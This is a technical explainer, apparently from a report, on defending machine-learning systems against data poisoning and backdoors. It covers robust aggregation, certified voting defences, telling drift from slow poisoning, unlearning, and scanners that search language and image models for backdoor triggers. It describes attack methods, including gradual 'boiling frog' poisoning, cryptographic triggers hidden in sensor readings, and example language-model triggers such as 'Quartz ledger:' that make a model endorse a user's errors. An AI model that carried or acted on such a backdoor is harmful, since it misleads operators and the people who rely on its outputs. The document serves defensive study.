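Here r_i is each reading, and the factor 1.486 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. If the nine honest readings are 2.90, 2.95, 2.95, 3.00, 3.00, 3.00, 3.05, 3.05 and 3.10, the median stays at 3.00 and the MAD is about 0.07. The false reading is now about 27 MADs from the median, and any sensible filter would remove it.

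*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applies this principle to an existing detector, which learns the main patterns of variation in a backbone network's traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends junk traffic along it, which makes large swings there look normal. This works against the original detector because it looks for the patterns with the greatest variance, and the junk traffic raises the variance on the attacker's route. The robust version looks for the patterns with the greatest MAD instead. Poisoning had little effect on it, and it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack.

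Robust statistics protect an estimate only up to the breakdown point, which is the fraction of the data an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For a median, that fraction is one half. An attacker who sends junk through a busy network controls far less than half of the data, but one who has compromised a level sensor can falsify every reading it sends. The median of those readings will then be false too, so robust statistics cannot help unless the filter compares that sensor with others.

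Poisoned data can also look normal. Severi and colleagues' malware attack used harmless files with correct labels. *Witches' Brew*, an attack on image classifiers used in the *Delta-Influence* (2024) tests, slightly alters correctly labelled pictures so that the trained model misclassifies a different picture chosen by the attacker. Someone checking the labels finds nothing wrong with any single example, because the harm comes from the examples' combined effect on training. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a response to a secret prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

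An imperfect filter is still useful. If it catches 90 per cent of an attack with 250 documents, 25 remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker would need to plant about 2,500 to be confident of success, which takes more effort and makes discovery more likely. But a filter that wrongly discards 1 per cent of a year's readings removes more than three and a half days of good data. Those readings are likely to come from the storms, pump tests and cold snaps that a detector most needs to learn. If it doesn't learn them, it will raise a false alarm at the next one.

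### When several sites train together

Utilities with too little data of their own can train a model together through federated learning. Each site trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a coordinator, which usually averages them. Because of this averaging, any one site can ruin the result.

Suppose four honest plants propose changing one weight by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and a fifth plant, controlled by an attacker, proposes 5.00. The average is 1.09, more than eight times the highest honest proposal. The median is 0.12. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest, also gives 0.12. Such methods are called robust aggregation, and they work as long as most plants are honest and the honest plants roughly agree.

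The attacker can respond by proposing 0.13 every time. No rule can reject that value as extreme, and over many rounds the small bias may add up. An honest site can also look like an attacker. If four plants draw on rivers and one desalinates seawater, the median will tend to exclude the fifth plant's proposals, and the shared model will work poorly there.

The sites that make up the majority also have to be independent. If one contractor maintains three of the five plants, a single stolen login may be enough to outvote the others. If all five plants download the same poisoned weather history, the poison gets through because every site proposes the same wrong change. NSA recommends secure multi-party computation for joint training, which lets parties compute a shared result without revealing their inputs. But a coordinator who cannot see the individual proposals cannot compare them, so the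 protected calculation itself has to include the median or the trimming.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (*Deep Partition Aggregation*, 2020) proved a guarantee that holds regardless of what the poisoned samples look like. Their method divides the training data into separate groups and trains one sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on each input, and the class with the most votes wins. A hash of each sample decides its group, so adding or removing other samples cannot change that group. Each poisoned sample therefore reaches only one sub-model and can change at most one vote.

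Suppose a maintenance model sorts pump faults into several types. It has 50 sub-models, of which 35 vote for a worn bearing, 10 for a misaligned shaft and five for other faults. Each vote that the attacker turns from bearing to shaft narrows the gap by two. Twelve poisoned samples could make the result 23 to 22, and the answer would stand. A thirteenth could make it 22 to 23. In general, the number of poisoned samples that the vote can tolerate is

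ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the method subtracts one from the gap first.) Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different group. The 12 additions therefore correspond to only six alterations.

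*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through training data. A trigger in the live input can activate only the sub-models that learned it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can fool the model without poisoned data or one who tampers with the finished weights.

The winner needs a lead of 500 votes to tolerate 250 poisoned samples. With exactly 500 sub-models, that would require a unanimous vote and a favourable rule for ties, so in practice an operator needs more than 500. Each sub-model would then learn from less than 0.2 per cent of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this splitting on three image tasks. The last column of the table shows how many training images could be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

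| Task | Training images | Sub-models | Clean accuracy | Poisoned images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
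| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a sub-model can learn something useful from 20 examples. On photographs and traffic signs, splitting the training data among more sub-models made them so inaccurate that their predictions no longer agreed, and the guarantee shrank.

Later work improved the method without escaping this tradeoff. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each sample contribute to several sub-models in a controlled pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat the voting method by more than a constant factor, provided that the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible. With voting, if a useful sub-model needs n samples, a plant with N samples can train at most N/n sub-models and tolerate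 at most about N/2n poisoned samples. A maintenance model that needs 1,000 examples to be useful would need about half a million to tolerate 250 poisoned ones, and few plants have recorded that many pump faults.

The guarantee is much stronger when only the labels are in doubt. Each sub-model can then learn the general structure of the data from all the samples and use its own group only for the labels. On CIFAR-10, a version with 1,000 sub-models tolerated 392 changed labels with a clean accuracy of 89.02 per cent. This could suit a plant whose sensor readings are well protected but whose maintenance logs are not.

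Sensor data needs to be divided into larger units. Minute-by-minute readings are so alike that a single afternoon of tampering could poison all 50 groups. If engineers instead assign whole days to groups by date, an attacker who falsifies one day's readings affects only one sub-model, and a lead of 25 votes protects the result against up to 12 days of tampering. However, each sub-model would then train on only about seven days from each year and might classify ordinary winter operation as an anomaly.

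The guarantee holds only if the models train on separate data. NSA also recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them. In one case, Kravchik and colleagues' poison did not carry over from one type of neural network to another. But if all the models train on data from the same historian, the poison reaches every one and could change any number of their votes.

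### Drift or attack?

A model's behaviour also changes without an attack when live data gradually diverges from the training data, for example because pumps wear, seasons change or customers move away. This is called drift. To tell drift from poisoning, NSA advises operators that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack.

The rule fails in both directions. NSA's own examples of drift include a company merger and a change of units from miles to kilometres. At least the change of units would alter the data abruptly, as would a new pump or a recalibrated sensor. Most abrupt changes in a plant can probably be traced to a work order.

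Gradual changes are the more serious problem, because an attacker can choose the speed. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on the type of network detector that *ANTIDOTE* was later designed to replace. The detector missed 4 per cent of attacks when trained on clean data from a real backbone network, and 24 per cent when the attacker added an average of 10 per cent to the traffic on the poisoned route during one week of training.

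They then spread the poisoning over several weeks, in an attack they called Boiling Frog. The detector was retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. The attacker began with a little junk traffic and added more each week. Once the detector had been trained on the first junk traffic as normal, it was less likely to flag the larger amount that followed. Growth of 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading detection.

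In the fuller 2009 study, Rubinstein and colleagues ran the slow attack on simulated traffic with no long-term drift, because their six months of real data changed too much for the ordinary detector to work consistently from one week to the next. The exact success rates may therefore not carry over to a live network. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the detector's inability to distinguish harmless drift from poisoning, which is evidence against the official rule.

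Filtering makes the rule even less reliable. An operator who removes abrupt changes from the training data forces any competent attacker to work gradually, as Kravchik and colleagues' attacker had to, so the poison that remains will look like drift. A slow change may therefore be poisoning too, although an unexplained sudden change is still a good reason to investigate.

Slow poisoning does have a speed limit. Consider a simple detector that compares each reading with a running average and accepts anything within a distance τ. If each accepted reading has a weight of 1/N in the new average, it can move that average by at most τ/N. To shift it by a distance d, the attacker needs at least

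N × d / τ

accepted readings. With N = 43,200 (30 days of minutes), τ = 20 centimetres and d = 1 metre, that is 216,000 readings, or 150 days of complete control over the sensor. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on the effectiveness of poisoning for detectors of this general type. A neural network has no such simple formula, but the example shows what operators can control: a longer history and a tighter tolerance both give them more time to notice.

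To use that time, they need to compare new data with data the attacker has not been altering. Suppose a signal grows by 5 per cent a week. A check that compares each week with the previous one and allows a 10 per cent change will never raise an alarm. The same check against a fixed reference week will raise one in the second week, when the total increase reaches 10.25 per cent. The reference should come from a period that the operator has investigated, and engineers should replace it deliberately, not automatically at each retraining.

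Genuine drift will set off this check too, so somebody has to look for a cause. A worn pump moves less water for the same electricity, and the flow meter, the power meter and the tank level should all reflect this. If one sensor drifts while its neighbours stay steady, either the sensor is failing or someone is falsifying its readings, and a technician with a separate gauge can confirm that the reading is wrong. Engineers can also test whether the drift is making the detector worse at catching overflows and leaks, by running each new detector on a set of simulated ones that they never use for training. Wear and seasonal changes are not especially likely to make the detector miss an overflow, so if its error on the simulated overflow falls towards the alarm threshold with every retraining, the operator should suspect poisoning even if each step is small.

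Software that detects drift automatically may also use machine learning, which makes it another possible target. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on drift detectors for malware classifiers.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If an operator suspects poisoning and knows how the intruder got in, provenance records show which data the intruder could have touched and which models used it. If the only clue is a wrong output, engineers can use influence functions, which estimate how much the output would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data. *Delta-Influence* uses influence functions to find poisoned examples so that engineers can then remove their effect.

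Deleting the poisoned records does not repair a model already trained on them, because their effect remains in the weights. In the notation used earlier, the operator has T(D ∪ P), the model trained on clean data D and poison P, and wants T(D). Retraining from scratch on D produces T(D) exactly. Machine unlearning adjusts the existing model to approximate T(D), which can save a great deal of computing time.

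Both approaches depend on finding the poison. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents in a language model's training text and investigators found 250. If the developer deletes those and retrains the model at great expense, the remaining 250 may be enough to restore the backdoor. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) stresses that retraining is the gold standard for deleting personal data on request, because the company knows what to delete, but that it fails when unidentified poison remains. Their method tries to remove the poison's whole effect using only a partial list of the poisoned data. Unlearning with this method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method it builds on.

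Unlearning gives uneven results even when all the poisoned data is known. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier, assuming the owner had already identified the poison. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. Success also varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. An operator should therefore test the model after unlearning rather than assume the poison has gone.

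*Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that attackers can also design poison to make unlearning slow. The attack works against approximate unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data. If a plant has to keep a detector out of service until the repair is finished, the delay may help the attacker as much as the original poison.

Another option is to continue training on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues tried this with the model that switched languages. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the original data. They had too few cases to explain the differences, so it is not yet known how much clean training would be enough.

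A plant's own detector rarely needs these shortcuts, because a model that reads forty sensors is small enough to retrain from scratch. Choosing the data is harder. In a case like Littleton's, the safe choice is a snapshot from before the intruders arrived. That snapshot doesn't include the past nine months of wear, so a detector trained on it will raise more false alarms. The operator can add later periods back one at a time, after comparing them with independent gauges and maintenance records. If the date of the break-in is uncertain, the operator has to choose between an older, safer snapshot and a newer one that would make the detector more accurate.

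Partitioned training reduces the retraining needed to remove poisoned data. If investigators find 12 poisoned samples, engineers need to retrain at most 12 of the 50 sub-models, because the others were not trained on those samples. Deciding whether to retrain is much harder for the supplier of a large language model, because retraining may take months and the customer cannot do it.

The operator should quarantine the poisoned records instead of deleting them, because engineers can use them as evidence of what the attacker wanted. The engineers can train one spare copy of the detector with the records and another without them, then look for inputs on which the two disagree. Those inputs may reveal which kind of sabotage the attacker was trying to hide.

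## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model?

Operators can retrain a model on cleaner data only if they have the data. A hospital that buys an image classifier, or a utility that downloads a language model, usually doesn't see what the supplier trained it on. Its staff don't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Several methods can search a finished model for backdoors, and the best have scored perfectly in blind tests. But at least one of these did little better than chance when the backdoors were weaker.

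*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoned fine-tuning it still does so, and its accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at about 88 per cent. But if the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. An ordinary acceptance test would be very unlikely to include those two words. In a control room, a model like this might confirm an engineer's mistaken belief that a valve is shut.

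### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to the input pattern that would activate a backdoor. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. If a small patch can push every image into one class, that class is unusually easy to reach. The method measures how easy each class is to reach:

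1. Choose an output class z and collect some clean images x.
2. Search for a mask m, which determines which pixels to change and how strongly, and a pattern p to put there, so that the model assigns every altered image to z.
3. Repeat the search for every other class.
4. Compare the sizes of the masks and look for one that is abnormally small.

The search in the second step minimises

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), z) + λ‖m‖

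where the sum runs over the clean images. The loss L is small when the model puts the altered images in class z. The second term keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a railway buys a camera model that sorts trackside signs into nine classes. Eight of the classes need masks of 80, 84, 88, 92, 94, 96, 100 and 104 pixels, while "line clear" needs only 14. The median is 92, and the median distance from it is 8 pixels. Multiplying that distance by the usual factor of about 1.5 gives a median absolute deviation of about 12. "Line clear" is therefore more than six deviations below the median, and Neural Cleanse treats anything beyond two as suspicious. The railway also gets an approximate picture of the trigger, which it can paste onto other images to confirm the effect.

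The comparison between classes does not work for the water-plant detector, which has only two outputs, alarm and no alarm. Its engineers could still search for the smallest change to the readings that stops the alarm on simulated overflows. But every detector, even one without a backdoor, can be fooled by some change, because an attacker can always move the readings back towards normal. The engineers would have to decide whether the change they found was suspiciously small without results from other classes to compare it with.

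Reconstruction also assumes that one trigger works on many inputs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reconstruction works against reusable patches but has difficulty when the attacker generates a different trigger for each image. Language models pose another difficulty because a trigger can be a writing style or sentence structure instead of a phrase, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks.

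### Inspecting weights and activations

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict whether a model has a backdoor. Engineers train many clean and backdoored models and calculate statistics of each one's weights, such as the median and largest value in every layer. The classifier then learns which statistics indicate a backdoor. Some versions sort the weights first because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Once the classifier is trained, checking a new model is quick and requires no test inputs.

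The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested this approach and many others in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes weight analysis as best suited to small models for which a reference collection exists. This method becomes less effective as models grow. A network much larger than its task requires also has spare capacity in which a backdoor can hide, so an operator has a security reason to prefer a model no larger than necessary.

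Few operators have a reference collection. A utility could train a hundred small detectors on its own data, poison half of them and use them to check a supplier's detector, but it could use one of its own clean detectors instead. For a fine-tuned model, the original model the supplier started from is a much better reference. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect when teams could examine the difference between the two models' weights. A buyer should therefore ask for the name and exact version of the original, although the comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

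Activation analysis looks at the values a model's internal units produce as it processes an input. A simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to separate the activations for inputs with a trigger from those without one. In TrojAI's tests on language models, such probes were very accurate and usually detected the trigger by about the fourth of 32 layers. However, the researchers trained each probe on examples containing the trigger. A buyer who had such examples would already know about the backdoor, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model after someone has found its trigger.

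Defenders who search a model's activations for a backdoor also need to know what to look for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes that read the language from the model's activations still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defence that looked there for early signs of French would have missed the trigger.

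### What the TrojAI tests showed

TrojAI gave research teams a set of clean and backdoored models to develop their detectors on, then ran the detectors on models the teams never saw. Its main score, the AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An operator can't tell from the AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold the operator chooses.

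| Task | Method | AUC | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models | Trigger reconstruction | About 0.9 | 3,839 models from three rounds and two newer attacks |
| Object detection, 2 model designs | Trigger reconstruction | 0.951 | One dataset |
| Object detection, varied designs | Trigger reconstruction | 0.926 | Several datasets |
| Detection of malicious PDF files | Classifier based on how much each part of an input affects the output | Up to 0.99 | One round |
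| Language models | Reconstruction of the planted output | 1.00 | Fixed sentences as triggers and outputs |

BAIT, the language-model winner, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a particular sentence, it will predict each word after the first with unusual confidence once it has the first word. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues in this way. The method suits a backdoor that always prints the same malicious command, but is poorly suited to one that makes a maintenance assistant give subtly bad advice in different words each time.

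Scanning speed also matters. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes to scan a model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours on average. The method behind the text and object-detection results above cut this to a few hundred seconds by first selecting the pairs of classes and the regions of the image most likely to be involved. A buyer checking one model before a ten-year deployment can wait 50 hours, but that is too slow for a repository that receives thousands of uploads a day.

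These scores depended heavily on how closely the hidden backdoors resembled the ones the teams had practised on. Reese and colleagues took image detectors from three successive rounds and tested them on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the others, while another team's later detectors carried over better. Across the programme, detectors worked fairly well on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the properties of the trigger.

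An attacker chooses all those details. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) shows that backdoors were significantly harder to find, using either trigger reconstruction or trained classifiers, when the attacker trained the model on poisoned data either more or less intensely than the standard benchmarks do.

The programme also tested backdoors with a lower attack success rate. In a 2023 question-answering round, the detectors did almost as well on these, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In a 2024 round on larger language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.00 on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

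A weak backdoor would do little to hide an hour-long overflow, because the detector would still raise an alarm in many of the 60 minutes. But an attacker who wants to get one malicious file past a hospital's malware classifier can keep trying. If the trigger works 30 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

Published research on defences is an even less reliable guide than these blind tests. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. More than 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and only about 20 per cent of the papers used the full ImageNet collection. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and rarely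 reported how long it took to run. Abad and colleagues retested a selection of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments under varied conditions, and some performed much worse than originally reported.

### Why clean models raise alarms

A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it much like a backdoor, and a detector may flag it as one. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural Trojans and describe false positives as a persistent challenge throughout the programme. In object detection, for instance, the search for a trigger could find patches that worked more than half the time on models without a backdoor.

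*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because a normal model contains a vast number of rules that look mechanically like backdoors. One example is a language model's rule to answer in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". TrojAI's results are evidence against so general a claim, since teams found many backdoors without that knowledge. But the post is persuasive that searching for backdoor-like rules would raise false alarms. It also suggests a more manageable task for operators, who can list the outputs that would be dangerous in their plant and search for inputs that produce them.

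Someone still has to interpret whatever the search finds. In a 2024 competition described by Reese and colleagues, 100 people looked at reconstructed triggers and picked the matching description from eight options. With one team's method, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5 per cent recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than chance. A reconstructed sensor pattern would probably be even harder to interpret, because three dips in a flow reading don't look like a familiar object.

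### Scanning language models for leaked triggers

Microsoft researchers have developed a scanner that makes use of language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well and can repeat them, trigger included. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger:

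1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects the text that the model generates under 510 different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur most often.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output more predictable and change the answer.
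4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them produces the behaviour of a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the fixed-phrase models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

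| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's developers had reported an average AUC of 0.98 on their own collection of models. The two results use different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But each scanner looked best in its own developers' tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either result.

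Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. At that rate, a company that scanned 1,000 clean models would get about 200 false alarms.

Triggers tend to be imprecise, which helps the scanner somewhat. In some models, one fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half of the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works.

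The last step of the scan also depends on what the operator is looking for. The researchers used one scoring rule for repeated phrases and another, based on a tool that finds security flaws, for insecure code. A utility worried about false maintenance advice would need a rule for that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a public account of the work, says that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one component of a broader defence.

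A trigger may leak much less if it is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This casts doubt on the starting point of Microsoft's scanner for this kind of trigger, although it wasn't a test of the complete scanner, which prompts the model differently.

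### Repairing a model that may be clean

An operator who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could try to repair it as a precaution. One established method, fine-pruning, is based on the observation that some units in a backdoored network respond only to the trigger, so they are almost inactive on clean inputs. Engineers run clean data through the model, remove the least active units until accuracy begins to fall, and then fine-tune the rest on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

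TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate, and a perfect repair has a fidelity of 1. A repair that cuts ASR from 100 to 10 per cent and lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored only 0.52. The attack still worked 24 per cent of the time, and pruning clean models left them 51 per cent accurate, so an operator who pruned a sound model as a precaution could ruin it. The best method described by Reese and colleagues scored 0.97 by correcting the model's activations while it ran. Few buyers would have anything like the material its developers used to train it: 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and examples of triggered images.

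Results on language models were much worse. On the leaderboard in late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40 per cent, but the repaired models scored 25 per cent on a four-option general knowledge test, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. Microsoft's researchers cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

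Backdoors are hard to find partly because a trigger can use the same parts of a language model as its ordinary work. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a planted language switch and identified the ten attention heads (components that determine which earlier words affect the next one) most involved in processing the trigger. Between three and six of them were also among the ten most involved in the model's normal choice of language, so removing the heads that process the trigger would probably damage the model's ordinary work.

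*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes the opposite difficulty in models with a similar switch. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the main stream of information between layers had more control over the switch. Engineers who remove the features that respond to the trigger may therefore lose a good warning signal and leave the backdoor working.

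### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Better detectors won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let f be a clean model, f̃ its backdoored counterpart, and D any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then

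|Pr[D(f) = 1] − Pr[D(f̃) = 1]|

is so small that the test is practically useless. The proofs rely on assumptions of the kind that underlie modern cryptography, namely that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a feasible time. They cover two situations.

One proof applies to any model, but only if the buyer can submit inputs and see outputs without inspecting the weights. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature:

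f̃(x) = z if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

Without the private key, a tester could submit inputs for centuries without finding a valid signature. At the water plant, an attacker could hide the signature in the last digits of the readings. A common signature type is 512 bits long, and a decimal digit holds about 3.3 bits, so forty sensors could carry it in four minutes of readings. Rounding the readings before they reach the model would destroy this trigger. The attacker might then use more significant digits, where changes would be easier to notice.

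The other proof holds even if the buyer has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. Their hidden layer has random weights, and training changes only the output layer. A dishonest supplier chooses hidden weights that look random but contain a secret direction, then trains the output layer honestly. Changing an input slightly in that direction alters the network's answer. Nobody can efficiently distinguish these weights from truly random ones without knowing the secret.

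Most current models learn the weights in all their layers, so this second proof doesn't cover them. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deeper networks, provided that the supplier first scrambles the network with a strong form of obfuscation, which hides how a program works while preserving what it does. A buyer could refuse a model in that form. The proofs rule out a general test that can certify any model as clean, but they don't imply that every backdoor is hard to find. TrojAI's teams found many, mostly ones that an attacker had planted by ordinary poisoned training.

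A different reply is to remove the backdoor without trying to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that this is possible if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer h(x) is a linear function with no constant term, because then

h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r)

for any r. Instead of giving the model the real input x, a program chooses a random r, asks the model for its answers to x + r and to r, and subtracts. It repeats this with other values of r and takes the median. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect, and an occasional wrong answer doesn't move the median.

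The change in a tank's level is a linear function of the inflow and outflow, so the published guarantees would cover a model that predicts it. An operator who knows a process is this simple, though, could fit a formula to its own measurements instead of buying a model. The guarantees also cover polynomials and some other functions, but not classifying X-rays or interpreting maintenance reports, where a learned model is hardest to replace.

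### What signatures, bills of materials and reproducible training prove

Since inspection can't certify a model, the buyer also needs evidence of how it was made and delivered. Reese and colleagues describe a plausible attack on public model collections in which someone downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. A buyer who checks the original publisher's signature would notice the substitution. The signature should cover the hashes of all the model's files, including its weights and settings, and the buyer's system should check it before loading the model.

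| Evidence | What it proves | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | The holder of a particular key approved exactly these files | A dishonest supplier, a stolen key or a backdoor from training |
| AI bill of materials | What the supplier declared as the model's components | A missing or false entry, or a poisoned component |
| Safe file format | Loading the weights runs no hidden program | A backdoor in the numbers themselves |
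| Reproducible training | The stated data, code and settings produce this model | Poison in the stated data |

An operator can easily invalidate a model's signature by changing the signed files. Compressing a model to fit on a small controller, for example, changes its weights, so the operator should sign the new version and record which original it came from. The weights can also change after the signature is checked. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that activate a backdoor by altering a single bit in a computer's memory, which a check of the stored file would not reveal.

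An AI bill of materials lists the original model, datasets, software libraries and versions behind a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, both have fields for machine-learning models. The list doesn't show that any component is safe. But if someone discovers a backdoor in a widely used model, a utility with thirty AI products could search its lists for that model in minutes instead of asking every vendor and waiting for replies.

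Some model file formats, such as the pickle format common in Python software, can run a program as soon as a computer opens the file. The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model file, which conventional scanners can look for, from a backdoor that the model has learned. An attacker can also hide a behaviour in code that comes with the model. Reese and colleagues consider such backdoors easier to find, because a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference.

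Reproducible training provides the strongest evidence of how a model was made. The supplier releases the data, code, settings and random seed (the number that determines every random choice), and an independent party repeats the training to see whether it produces the same weights. However, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training, so the weights don't match exactly even if everyone was honest. If the independent party accepts a near match, an attacker has some room to hide small changes.

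The choice of seed also matters. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the attacker hides the backdoor in weights that are supposed to be random. If the supplier provides those weights, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor. The buyer and supplier should therefore fix the random source together before training begins. Repeating the training is feasible for a detector that trains in an hour, but hardly anyone could afford to do it for a large language model.

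All these checks need a root of trust, a source that the buyer accepts without further proof. Many buyers in effect use the repository from which they download the model. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a widely used repository for models and datasets, shows the risk. After a break-in, customers need to know whether anyone altered the files they use. They can't tell from hashes kept in the same repository, because the intruder may have replaced those too, so they would have to rely on the repository's own investigation.

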